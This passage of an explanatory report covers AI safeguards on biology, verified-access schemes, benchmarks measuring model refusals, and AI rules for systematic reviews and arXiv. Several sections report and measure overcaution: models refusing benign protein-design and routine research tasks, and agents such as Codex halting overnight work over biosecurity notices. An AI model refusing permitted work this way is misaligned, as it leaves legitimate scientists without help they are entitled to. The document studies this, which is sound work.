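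Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, did not change this. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in computer security, partly because it now allowed users to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop attacks that exploit them. It also announced an access programme for advanced biology, developed with the US government.

### The evidence for the remaining block

Anthropic claims that Fable 5 could significantly help someone build a biological weapon, but outsiders have had little opportunity to test this. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment, says that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic let third parties examine an almost final version of Mythos 5.1 for some other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, but disclosed no comparable independent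 evaluation of chemical and biological risks.

IntuitionLabs reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did review an unredacted risk assessment and 110 pages of additional material. The two accounts may concern different assessments. Either way, reading a company's evidence is a weaker check than running an experiment, and no one has yet published a laboratory trial of uplift from a 2026 model.

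US intelligence agencies said in their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This makes misuse more plausible, but it does not show that Fable would give those states anything their own scientists lack.

There is also little evidence of how much harm the block prevents. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, notes that the newest models have much tighter safeguards and reject dual-use biology entirely. But in the misuse cases Anthropic reported in September, one platform had turned to a rival's model, and a scientist had got a complete grant application from Opus 5, which answers the questions Fable does not. People blocked from using Anthropic's best model can therefore still get some help from other models.

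How much that matters to honest scientists depends on the gap in ability between the models. Later figures from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest that the gap can be small. In a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. For this task, the safeguards may restrict a scientist more than the choice of model does. On a broader test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards, scored 74.6%. But those scores average over many tasks that the safeguards never affect, so the safeguards could affect a virologist's work much more than the narrow gap suggests.

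Anthropic has commercial interests in biology too. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments, bought a biotechnology start-up for about $400 million in stock and plans early drug research on diseases that other companies neglect. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Howard's objection could still apply if Anthropic lets its own scientists use abilities that it withholds from competing drug developers. But the block also turns away paying customers. According to DIGIT, in the week that Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was launching Claude Science, a product for researchers, and offering credits to projects with an initial emphasis on biology and biomedicine. A company that wanted only to make money would have had good reason to let those customers use its best model.

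### How scientists can get verified access

Anthropic offers professional biologists managed access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved users Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. The programme was open only by invitation in early September, but by late November researchers could apply. Approval does not remove every restriction, since Mythos 5.1 also runs safety classifiers, according to IntuitionLabs.

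OpenAI has two comparable schemes. The first, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers the company's general models. The second covers GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. The Research tier includes the newest and most capable model and requires a further review.

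| Scheme, late 2026 | Who may apply | Main checks | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers, with access going to vetted organisations | Vetting that Anthropic describes only in outline | No public list |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose | No limit stated on the form |
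| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with a business agreement, and academic laboratories | Organisation, intended use, security, government identity document | Academic plan only for US universities |

The terms of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research require an organisation to name someone responsible for monitoring insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, although government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI looks for procedures to report misconduct and security systems that limit access to people with an approved need, according to *Request access*.

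Data retention can exclude a project even if its scientists pass every check. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is preparing a system that would make this retention unnecessary by running automated checks on data the customer stores. Until then, some security customers with existing zero-retention agreements may keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2, but this exception does not cover the life sciences programme. OpenAI does not train on its enterprise customers' data by default, but approval for GPT-Rosalind does not in itself include zero retention, and the enterprise protections do not automatically cover the academic plan. Scientists with patient records or controlled genetic data would have to check whether their own agreements allow the provider to retain the data.

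Verified access also makes published work harder to repeat. OpenAI does not let approved organisations give outsiders access through a public tool or service, so a reader who wants to rerun an analysis on the same model needs separate approval.

### Small and poorer institutions

Scientists have complained that these rules favour large, rich institutions. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a researcher worries that the rules will widen inequalities for scientists in Brazil and elsewhere. A virologist in Taiwan writes that OpenAI blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells, and that the university has no institutional account through which to apply for access. An immunology student in the United States, whose department pays for a personal account, says the limits affect half of their work and they cannot apply as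 an individual.

These complaints are anonymous and come from people angry enough to post, so they cannot show how common the problem is. But OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers with beneficial projects.

OpenAI's published rules support part of the complaint. Individuals cannot apply for Trusted Access for Biology Research themselves, so a scientist with a personal subscription needs someone authorised to represent the institution. But the institution need not already be a customer. Applicants without an OpenAI organisation number can leave it off the form, and those without a signed agreement come under the standard terms. The virologist's university in Taiwan could therefore probably apply. It would need a willing administrator, security procedures that meet the conditions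 and perhaps a lawyer to approve the liability clause. A large university has such staff, but a small one may decide that a single virologist's project is not worth the effort.

Some of the inequality in access to GPT-Rosalind is explicit. A laboratory at an American university can apply for an academic plan with free seats, but one in São Paulo or Taipei has to go through an organisation with a business agreement. Even the American plan excludes access through OpenAI's programming interface, which laboratories would need in order to build the model into their own software.

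Price seems to be a smaller obstacle at Anthropic, which has offered 10,000 scientists around the world a year's subscription, with standard seats free and larger ones at $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at any academic or non-profit research institution can register. But the offer limits biologists and chemists to Opus-class models, so it does not get them past the block on Fable. They still need the verification programme, and Anthropic has published too little about its criteria to show whether a small laboratory would qualify.

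Lighter checks are possible. Carter and Butchello's framework uses them for medium-risk tools accessed through the developer's server, and IBBIS considers applicants with no affiliation. General models with advanced biological abilities may deserve stricter checks than a single-purpose tool. But requiring an institution to accept legal liability does not make it easier to judge whether a particular scientist is trustworthy.

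Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied for access, how many it rejected or how long they waited. Figures by country and type of institution would show whether small institutions fail the checks or never apply. Without such figures, the rules are better evidence than the complaints, and they make OpenAI's less restricted models harder to access for a scientist outside a well-organised institution.

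The American student on the forum proposed vetting individuals every year, using background checks, transcripts, grant numbers and publications. This would help people whose institutions won't apply for them, though the student admitted that background checks would be easiest for US citizens.

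## Measuring refusals of legitimate biology requests

Several groups have sent the same legitimate biology requests to many AI models and counted the refusals. They did this because refusal rates cannot be calculated from forum complaints, and a developer's figures usually cover only its own models.

The method for measuring refusals of legitimate biology requests comes from general studies of over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a set of such questions that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, showed that a small change in wording could decide whether a model answered. OR-Bench later compared 32 models. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues note in *BioTIER* (2026) that the models that blocked more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. Neither test was specific to biology.

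### One task, three proteins

*RefusalBench*, published in May 2026, consists of 141 requests for help with protein design, in 47 sets of three. The requests in each set share the same task and differ only in their target. The target might be an ordinary human protein in the benign version and a toxin or viral protein on an official control list in the dual-use version. The borderline version falls in between. If a model answers the benign version and refuses the dual-use one, the type of task cannot be the reason.

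The researchers ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models. Other AI models, usually three, judged whether each answer was a refusal. Another 15 prompts were open requests for something harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. The researchers expected a well-adjusted model to refuse these at least 95% of the time.

On the 141 main prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These rates count only direct refusals and indirect ones, where the model deflects or answers a different question. The study also gives a range of 0.6% to 94.9%, apparently because it sometimes counts blank, cut-off or off-topic answers as refusals. The table below uses the first measure, which is better because a blank answer may be a technical fault.

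### Youden's J

A model can have a high refusal rate because it refuses benign requests as well as dual-use ones. *RefusalBench* therefore uses Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, calculated here as the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would score 1, and one that refused both equally often would score 0.

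Suppose two models each receive 100 benign and 100 dual-use prompts. Model A refuses 80 of the benign prompts and 95 of the dual-use ones, so its J is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. Model B refuses 5 of the benign prompts and 70 of the dual-use ones, so its J is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. Model A refuses more than twice as many prompts as Model B but is much worse at distinguishing dual-use prompts from benign ones.

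Model B answers 30 dual-use prompts and model A only 5, so model B is not necessarily the better choice. J weights a percentage point of missed hazards the same as a percentage point of false positives, but a developer who fears one catastrophic answer might prefer model A. However, malicious users are rare, which favours model B.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
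| Grok 4.20 | 3% | 54% | 82% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 52% | 88% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 3% | 17% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.00 |

xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best J of the 19 models but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi refused the most and hardly discriminated.

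Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both scored about 0.67, and Opus 4.7 fell to 0.23. All three refused every dual-use prompt, so the decline came entirely from benign prompts. Opus 4.7 mostly refused 21 benign prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. The researchers call this a regression with no gain in safety. That is true for these prompts, but they did not test requests disguised to get past the safeguards, and a stricter model might catch more of those.

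The project's leaderboard has since added Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts and scored 0.43. Two of the three judges had changed by then, but that should make little difference for Claude models, because most of their refusals seem to be filter messages, which the researchers count without a judge.

### Differences between developers

After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the other models. Odds are the ratio of refusals to answers, so this does not mean 21 times as many refusals. On benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused 44% and the others 13%. The estimate is imprecise because it includes so few Anthropic models, and the data are compatible with odds about 6 to 78 times as high. American and Asian models did not differ detectably, but the test included too few of them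 to rule out a difference.

Refusal rates also varied by type of task. Even for harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. A laboratory that only studies proteins might therefore rarely notice the safeguards, while one that designs proteins would often encounter refusals.

These figures describe the whole service a customer gets, including any filters around the model. In a follow-up with five models and 36 of the prompts, the researchers varied the general instructions given to each model before the question. The refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from zero to 87% when the instructions said to refuse if in doubt. Opus 4.7's rate changed by less than six percentage points.

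Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of benign prompts when the instructions described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher, up from 42% without that description. The increase may be chance, since there were only 12 benign prompts, but the result gives honest scientists no reason to expect fewer refusals if they explain who they are. For that, they would need a scheme that verifies their credentials.

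At the other extreme, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful prompts. Eight other models also fell short of the 95% standard. Most of these models rarely refused benign prompts either, but this counts little in their favor because they refused few prompts of any kind.

### Whether a dual-use prompt deserves a refusal

Youden's J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success. This is the study's weakest assumption, because those prompts keep a legitimate research context and are dual-use only because of their target. A scientist who wants a protein that blocks a toxin, perhaps as an antidote, could send such a prompt. A model would have to refuse all such requests to score a perfect 1, which may be a reasonable policy for anonymous users but would be a bad one for a vetted laboratory.

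This assumption greatly affects the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused only 17% of dual-use prompts but 96% of the openly harmful ones. If J is calculated with the openly harmful prompts instead, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97. The leaderboard uses this second version, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table above. A weakness of the second version is that a careful attacker would not state a harmful purpose openly.

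Gemini also did not fully answer most dual-use prompts. In 64% of cases it gave a partial answer with caveats, which does not count as a refusal. Eight other models often hedged in the same way. The study did not examine whether the partial answers would be useful to an attacker or a scientist.

The use of AI judges is another reason for caution. Their labels mostly matched, but they could all make the same mistakes, and a human expert reviewed only a tenth of the 257 answers on which they disagreed most. In the follow-up, one judge labelled 58% of the answers it assessed as non-responsive, though many were long technical texts, so the researchers stopped counting that category as refusals. Such labelling errors matter most for models that hedge.

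The researchers also work for a company that uses such tools, so they have an interest in fewer refusals. But they have published the 141 main prompts and their code, so anyone who suspects bias can repeat the test.

### A second test with milder results

Marshall and colleagues work at SecureBio, which has more reason to worry about permissive models. They tested 52 models on the 542 prompts in BioTIER, running each prompt ten times on each model. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. They judged 398 too dangerous to answer for the general public and 144 safe to answer for everyone.

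Most models answered more than 98% of the safe prompts. The main exceptions were again from Anthropic. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76% and Opus 4.7 answered 79%, while most other recent Claude models answered between 86% and 89%. They mainly refused prompts about topics close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that over-refusal is "a minority failure mode" for most general-access models.

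The BioTIER results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign protein-design prompts but no more than about 2% of BioTIER's safe prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused 91% of the benign protein-design prompts but a similarly small share of BioTIER's safe ones, and it refused fewer than 30% of the prompts that Marshall's team considered dangerous.

The prompts explain part of the gap. Marshall's safe prompts were generally shorter and more conceptual, whereas the protein-design prompts asked for practical work. A student asking about viruses should therefore expect a refusal rate similar to the BioTIER result, and a protein engineer one closer to the *RefusalBench* result. But one model's rates differ by about 90 percentage points, a gap so large that settings, or the service each team used to access the model, probably contributed. Neither figure should be quoted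 as the model's general refusal rate.

The results also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, weeks after their first runs, Marshall and colleagues retested four models on the dangerous prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 74%, up from 46%. GPT-5.5 dropped from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20 from 80% to 68%, while Opus 4.8 barely changed. On the safe prompts, all four stayed within about two percentage points of their earlier scores. Gemini's developer had therefore strengthened its safeguards with almost no effect on the harmless requests in this test, which suggests that the trade-off seen in OR-Bench is not inevitable.

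Neither project has yet published results for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, or the Fable 5 biology classifier, which Anthropic retrained in August.

### How one refusal can stop a pipeline

A scientist who gets a refusal in a conversation can rephrase the question at once, but an automated research pipeline may have nobody watching to do so. An AI agent might retrieve a protein's sequence, predict its structure, propose changes and write the code for the next program. If it refuses one of these steps, the later steps won't have the input they need.

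Even a low refusal rate could disrupt a multi-step pipeline. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, only about 60% of runs would finish. In practice, refusals cluster by type of task, so some pipelines would never be interrupted and others would fail at the same step however often they were rerun.

One forum user describes such a failure in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The user had a deadline in August and had counted on OpenAI's Codex agent to work on a research task overnight. Codex stopped and displayed a notice about biological security risks. It displayed the same notice when the user asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed.

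*BioSecBench-Refusal* measures refusals over whole tasks of this kind. It has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Its developers ran all the tasks on 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every pairing refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which would make its J negative.

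The two published examples suggest why. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom development. The other is a request for help producing a toxic protein that is described only in an attached file. A filter that reacts to words would block the wrong request, because only the harmless one names a toxin. Most refusals came from developers' filters, before the model had examined any files. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

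The negative scores partly reflect the test's design, because its developers deliberately hid the hazards from simple filters and filled the routine tasks with alarming vocabulary. They point out that a model that refuses a routine task is stricter than the journal that published the method, though they do not claim that every routine task is safe.

A newer model may avoid the problem. LatchBio, which helped develop the test, reports that the latest version of xAI's Grok 4.6 was the only model to refuse more than half of the hazardous tasks and answer more than half of the routine ones. It apparently did so by reasoning about the experiment's purpose, with a filter blocking hardly anything. LatchBio gives no exact scores, and earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did considerably worse.

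Refusals can also interfere with safety research. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* tests whether an AI agent can use specialised biological models to redesign a viral protein. Three of the six leading models tested reportedly refused every task. The workflow is dual-use, so the refusals may have been right, but they prevent evaluators from measuring what the models could do. Frequent refusals also limited SecureBio's analysis of an unreleased model.

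*RefusalBench* suggests choosing a model for each step of a pipeline based on the task's type and risk. That might allow some legitimate projects to continue, but attackers can switch models too. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts in BioTIER. Marshall's team checked only whether the answers contained what the prompt requested, not whether they were correct, so this does not show that DeepSeek would help attackers much. But it does mean that one company's strict filter may hinder its own customers more than it hinders a determined attacker.

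### From refusals to lost research

None of these tests measures how much research the refusals prevent. A scientist whose request is refused might rephrase it, switch models or do the work by hand, and the project is lost only if they give up. The studies of engineered mice and human genes came closer to measuring lost research because they counted the publications that followed. Nobody has done this for AI refusals, and the models may be too new for any effect to show in publications.

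There is little direct evidence from scientists either. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who says of using leading AI models for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration." Boyle helped write the benchmark, so he is not a typical user. No survey of affected researchers appears to have been published. A useful survey would sample biologists whether or not they had complained, and ask how often models refused their requests, how long the refusals delayed them and whether they finished the work another way.

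## AI rules in systematic reviews and on arXiv

The preprint server arXiv and the organisations that publish systematic reviews announced rules in autumn 2025. Most of the restrictions described so far try to keep dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it, but these organisations are more worried that AI will fill the scientific record with errors. The review organisations let authors use AI if they can show it works. ArXiv stopped taking computer science reviews and position papers that had not already passed peer review.

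### The joint statement

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence jointly issued *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Under the statement, review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI.

Authors must also justify each use of an AI tool by showing that the tool is methodologically sound, will not undermine the review's conclusions and suits that particular review. A tool tested only on drug trials might do badly in a review of farming methods. Authors can cite published evaluations, point to a similar review that justified the same tool, or try the tool on a sample of their own material. People must oversee whatever the tool does.

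The reporting rule covers any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, how biased it is or how certain the overall evidence is. Authors report the tool's name, version, date of use and purpose, the evidence that it works, its limitations and any financial interest they have in it. They should publish their prompts, outputs and code where practical. They generally need not report help with spelling or grammar. They should describe their planned use of AI in the protocol, and the statement includes a template paragraph for this.

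Tool makers should publish how their product works, its terms of use, full evaluations and any known biases, for example if they trained it only on papers in English. The four organisations have no power over software companies, but authors will find a tool hard to justify if its maker discloses too little, which gives the company a commercial reason to comply.

### RAISE and the missing threshold

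The statement applies a longer set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). Nine of the statement's 13 authors also helped write RAISE, so the statement is not an independent endorsement. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a survey drew 164 responses, a single paper followed in September 2024, and a second version in three papers appeared in summer 2025. The team has since updated that version twice and submitted it to a journal. The joint statement used a draft of version 2.1, and the current text appears to date from April 2026, according to the software company Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*.

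The newer material includes a "responsible handover framework", a checklist for deciding whether to trust a tool with a task. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, explain its five parts:

1. what the tool is for, and whether that matches the task;
2. where its training and testing data came from;
3. whether anyone has validated it, and whether it performs well enough;
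4. whether the team has the skills and money to use it;
5. whether its terms, licences and documentation are acceptable.

The team then decides whether to use the tool, use it with precautions, or not use it. It should consider not using the tool if the only evidence comes from the developer, or if nobody can audit the output.

The third part depends on a standard that the field has not defined. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that reviewers have not agreed on how well a tool must perform. Two teams could therefore look at the same results for the same tool and, in good faith, reach opposite decisions. In April 2026, Cochrane researchers published the protocol for CESAR, a study that will test automated methods inside real reviews and may help to set a standard.

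### What AI could save

The two most important measures in screening are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of eligible studies that a reviewer or tool keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it excludes. Low specificity takes up time, because somebody has to read the extra papers, but low sensitivity leaves eligible studies out of the review.

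*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three general models on five reviews, each with 485 to 3,966 records to screen and 20 to 70 eligible studies. These are the results for titles and abstracts.

| Model | Eligible studies kept | Reduction in screening work |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 90–100% | 62–97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90–100% | 65–97% |
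| Qwen 2.5 | 77–89% | 76–99% |

Of the three models, Qwen saved the most work but also missed the most studies, so a developer who advertised only the time saved would make the worst model look like the best.

Regularly updated reviews may be an easier case. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports that a model kept every study that ended up in one such "living" review and cut the screening for updates by about 80%. The researchers had repeatedly refined their prompts, and they warn that extracting data from the papers remains difficult.

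*Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly extracted 84.4% of the items in one outside data set. The team then adjusted its method and reached 96.3% on the same data, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the adjusted method works on new data. They concluded that the system could help a human reviewer but could not yet replace one for extracting numbers, which a meta-analysis needs.

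### otto-SR and the 12 Cochrane reviews

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, June 2025) reported that otto-SR, which uses OpenAI models to screen papers and extract their data, had reproduced and updated a whole issue of Cochrane reviews, 12 in all, in two days. Cao estimated that the same work would take people about 12 work-years.

The revised abstract of the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes four tests. In the first, otto-SR screened 32,357 records from five reviews, with the original reviews' decisions treated as correct. Its sensitivity was 96.7%, against 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and specificity was about 98% for both. In the second, it extracted 4,495 data points with 93.1% accuracy, against 79.7% for the researchers. The third compared its judgements of bias with a reference standard. Agreement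 was very high on two common scales (0.98 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and lower on a scale for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

In the fourth test, Otto-SR reran the Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. It found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. With those studies included, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. If that range was calculated in the usual way, it wrongly excluded no studies in nine of the 12 reviews and at least one in each of the other three.

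There are good reasons to be cautious about otto-SR's impressive results. Its developers tested it themselves, and hardly anyone else can. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* says that the tool was still unreleased in 2026, and the librarian who compiled the page spoke to the developers in July 2025 but could not assess the tool without access. A Cochrane author would have trouble justifying its use today under RAISE's checklist.

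The human comparison also looks weak. Cao describes it as the traditional two-person workflow, but the screeners missed 18% of the eligible studies. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts misses 13%, and two people should miss fewer. The tests differ because otto-SR's also included decisions on full papers, but its human screeners may have been unusually poor. They had probably also spent less time on each topic than the original reviewers, whose decisions counted as correct.

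Another doubt is that the models may well have been trained on the answers, since Cochrane reviews are public. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare this to a medical student scoring 95% after reading a leaked exam paper. Some of the 50 extra studies may also be newer than the original reviews, since otto-SR updated the reviews as well as repeating them, in which case the original authors did not miss those studies.

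The two-day figure is the most misleading, because it presumably covers only the computer's part. According to the revised abstract, two people checked every discrepancy, and the new meta-analyses used the checked results. The revised abstract no longer gives the two-day or 12-work-year figures, but a May 2026 conference abstract by Cao repeats both and calls the performance "superhuman".

### How one missed trial can change a result

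At 95% sensitivity, a review with 20 eligible trials will miss one on average, and the chance of missing none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Suppose all 20 trials test a drug for pain on a 100-point scale and are the same size, so that each has a standard error of 4 points. The average benefit across the trials is 2 points. The standard error of that average is 4/√20 = 0.89, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 3.8 points. The interval excludes zero, so the reviewers report that the drug works slightly.

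If the tool misses one trial, in which patients improved by 8 points, the remaining 19 have an average benefit of (40 − 8)/19 = 1.7 points and a standard error of 0.92. The interval becomes −0.1 to 3.5, so the review reports no significant effect. If the missed trial had shown a benefit of 2 points instead, the average would have stayed at 2 and the conclusion would not have changed.

This example starts close to the borderline, where small changes matter most. A review with a large, consistent effect could lose several trials without harm. A tool that loses studies of one kind, such as those with badly written or translated abstracts, is a more serious danger. If those trials tend to have different results, losing them shifts the average in a predictable direction, and nothing in the review reveals the shift.

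People also miss studies, so AI screening should be compared with what a team would do without it. If one person screening alone misses 13% of eligible studies, a review with 20 trials loses two or three. Flemyng and colleagues suggest adding AI as a second reader in rapid reviews, where single screening is common. If the AI misses 3.3%, as otto-SR did, and a study is excluded only when both reject it, the loss falls to 0.13 × 0.033, or about 0.4%. In practice it would be higher, because an unclear abstract is likely to mislead both the person and the AI. Some teams keep two human reviewers and add AI as a third. *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in that role on orthopaedic papers.

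### Whether the rules slow reviews

The joint statement does not require anyone to wait for permission, so any delay comes from the extra work of validating a tool, checking its output and reporting it. Flemyng and colleagues concede that a pilot takes time, effort and skill, but they do not estimate how much.

A rough calculation suggests that a small pilot would take little of the time that AI screening saves. The largest of the five reviews in the three-model test had 3,966 records. If a person needs a minute for each abstract, two people would spend 132 hours on screening, and replacing one of them with AI would save 66 hours. If the person replaced still screened 500 records to check the tool, the saving would drop to about 58 hours.

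Such a pilot gives a poor estimate of sensitivity. That review had only 20 eligible studies, so a random 500 records would contain two or three of them. To be 95% confident that a tool keeps at least 95% of eligible studies, a team would need to see it find 59 out of 59, and most of the five reviews had fewer than 59 eligible studies. A team starting a new review can therefore detect a tool that fails badly, but it cannot establish on its own that a tool is sensitive enough.

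This is a strong argument for shared evaluations such as CESAR, which could spread the work of testing over many reviews. Testing a tool is also easier when a team updates a published review, because the team already has a list of studies that belong in it and can see immediately whether the tool finds them. The team should use different studies to refine its instructions and to test them, or the results will overstate how well the tool performs.

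Human checking need not cancel the time that AI tools save. If Cao's estimate of the traditional effort is right, the 12 reviews would take one work-year instead of 12, even if otto-SR needed a month of human checking for each review. Human oversight would then take up about a twelfth of the time that the tool could save. A tool that makes more mistakes would need more checking and save less time.

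It is harder to compare outdated reviews with wrong ones, because none of these studies measures how much either harms patients or how many errors the rules prevent. The otto-SR rerun hints at the effect of outdated reviews, since the significance of a result changed in three of 12. But that sample is small and wasn't chosen to represent reviews in general, and some of the changes may reflect studies missed the first time. The retracted trials show that badly distorted reviews do reach clinical guidelines.

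Readers can more easily tell that a systematic review is out of date than that a tool wrongly excluded a trial, because reviews normally state when the last search was done. That favours some checking even when it delays a review, unless the old answer is probably dangerous or there is no answer yet. In a new epidemic, a review that includes 95% of the trials this week may be more useful than a complete one in a year. Flemyng and colleagues allow for this by asking authors to consider who will use the review and how much error they can tolerate.

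### Safety filters during screening

Rules meant to ensure that AI tools are reliable could also miss errors caused by rules meant to prevent misuse. A review of suicide prevention, domestic violence or a dangerous virus involves thousands of abstracts on subjects that safety filters are designed to detect. If a filter blocks some of these abstracts, the AI tool screening them may drop them from the review.

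The effect of a refusal depends on the software. A typical script sends each abstract to a model and is written to handle a reply of "include" or "exclude". If the model refuses, badly written code might count the refusal as an exclusion or skip the record, and nobody would notice. A fallback like Claude Fable 5's would at least return a decision, though not always by the same standard.

This could plausibly distort a review, but there is little direct evidence that it has, and the size of the risk is unknown. The main results of the screening studies above count missed eligible studies without separating refusals from mistakes, so the sensitivity figure would hide a filter's effect. The nearest evidence comes from the BioTIER tests, in which most models answered nearly all the harmless biology questions but some Claude models refused more of them. Those tests used questions rather than abstracts,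 and they did not cover suicide or violence.

Protecting a review against this would take little work, because the script can send every refused record to a person. If a filter blocked 2% of 3,000 abstracts, that person would have 60 to read, which would take about an hour. Authors could also report the number of refusals. The statement's list does not mention refusals, but they would fit under the limitations that authors already have to describe. If many teams reported them, it would soon be clear whether the problem is real.

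### arXiv's rule

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors must supply proof of acceptance. The rule does not affect ordinary research papers.

ArXiv's volunteer moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and in its announcement arXiv said language models had made them fast and easy to write. It described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies", as quoted by 404 Media. ArXiv called the change stricter enforcement of an old policy, since it had only ever accepted review articles at the moderators' discretion. It said other sections might make the same change.

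The announcement contained no data on AI-generated papers, but Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tried to provide some in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. They used a language model to sort arXiv papers into reviews (including position papers) and other research, then ran two detectors of AI-written text on the titles and abstracts. One detector, Pangram, flagged 43.3% of computer science reviews from 2025 and 23.3% of other papers. The other flagged 28.2% and 18.9%. Both results support arXiv's claim that reviews are more often AI-written.

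But reviews are a small part of the section. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that 4,783 AI-generated reviews appeared in 2025, along with 26,801 other AI-generated papers. Their totals do not exactly match their percentages, but both give about six other AI-generated papers for every review. They conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

That conclusion goes too far, because they could study only the papers arXiv had posted. Moderators also spend time on papers they reject, and arXiv did not provide data on those. If moderators had already been turning away most of the worthless reviews, counting only posted papers would understate the burden. A flagged abstract doesn't prove that a machine wrote the whole paper, either. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58% of them. Many authors had apparently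 used AI for the abstract and written much of the rest themselves.

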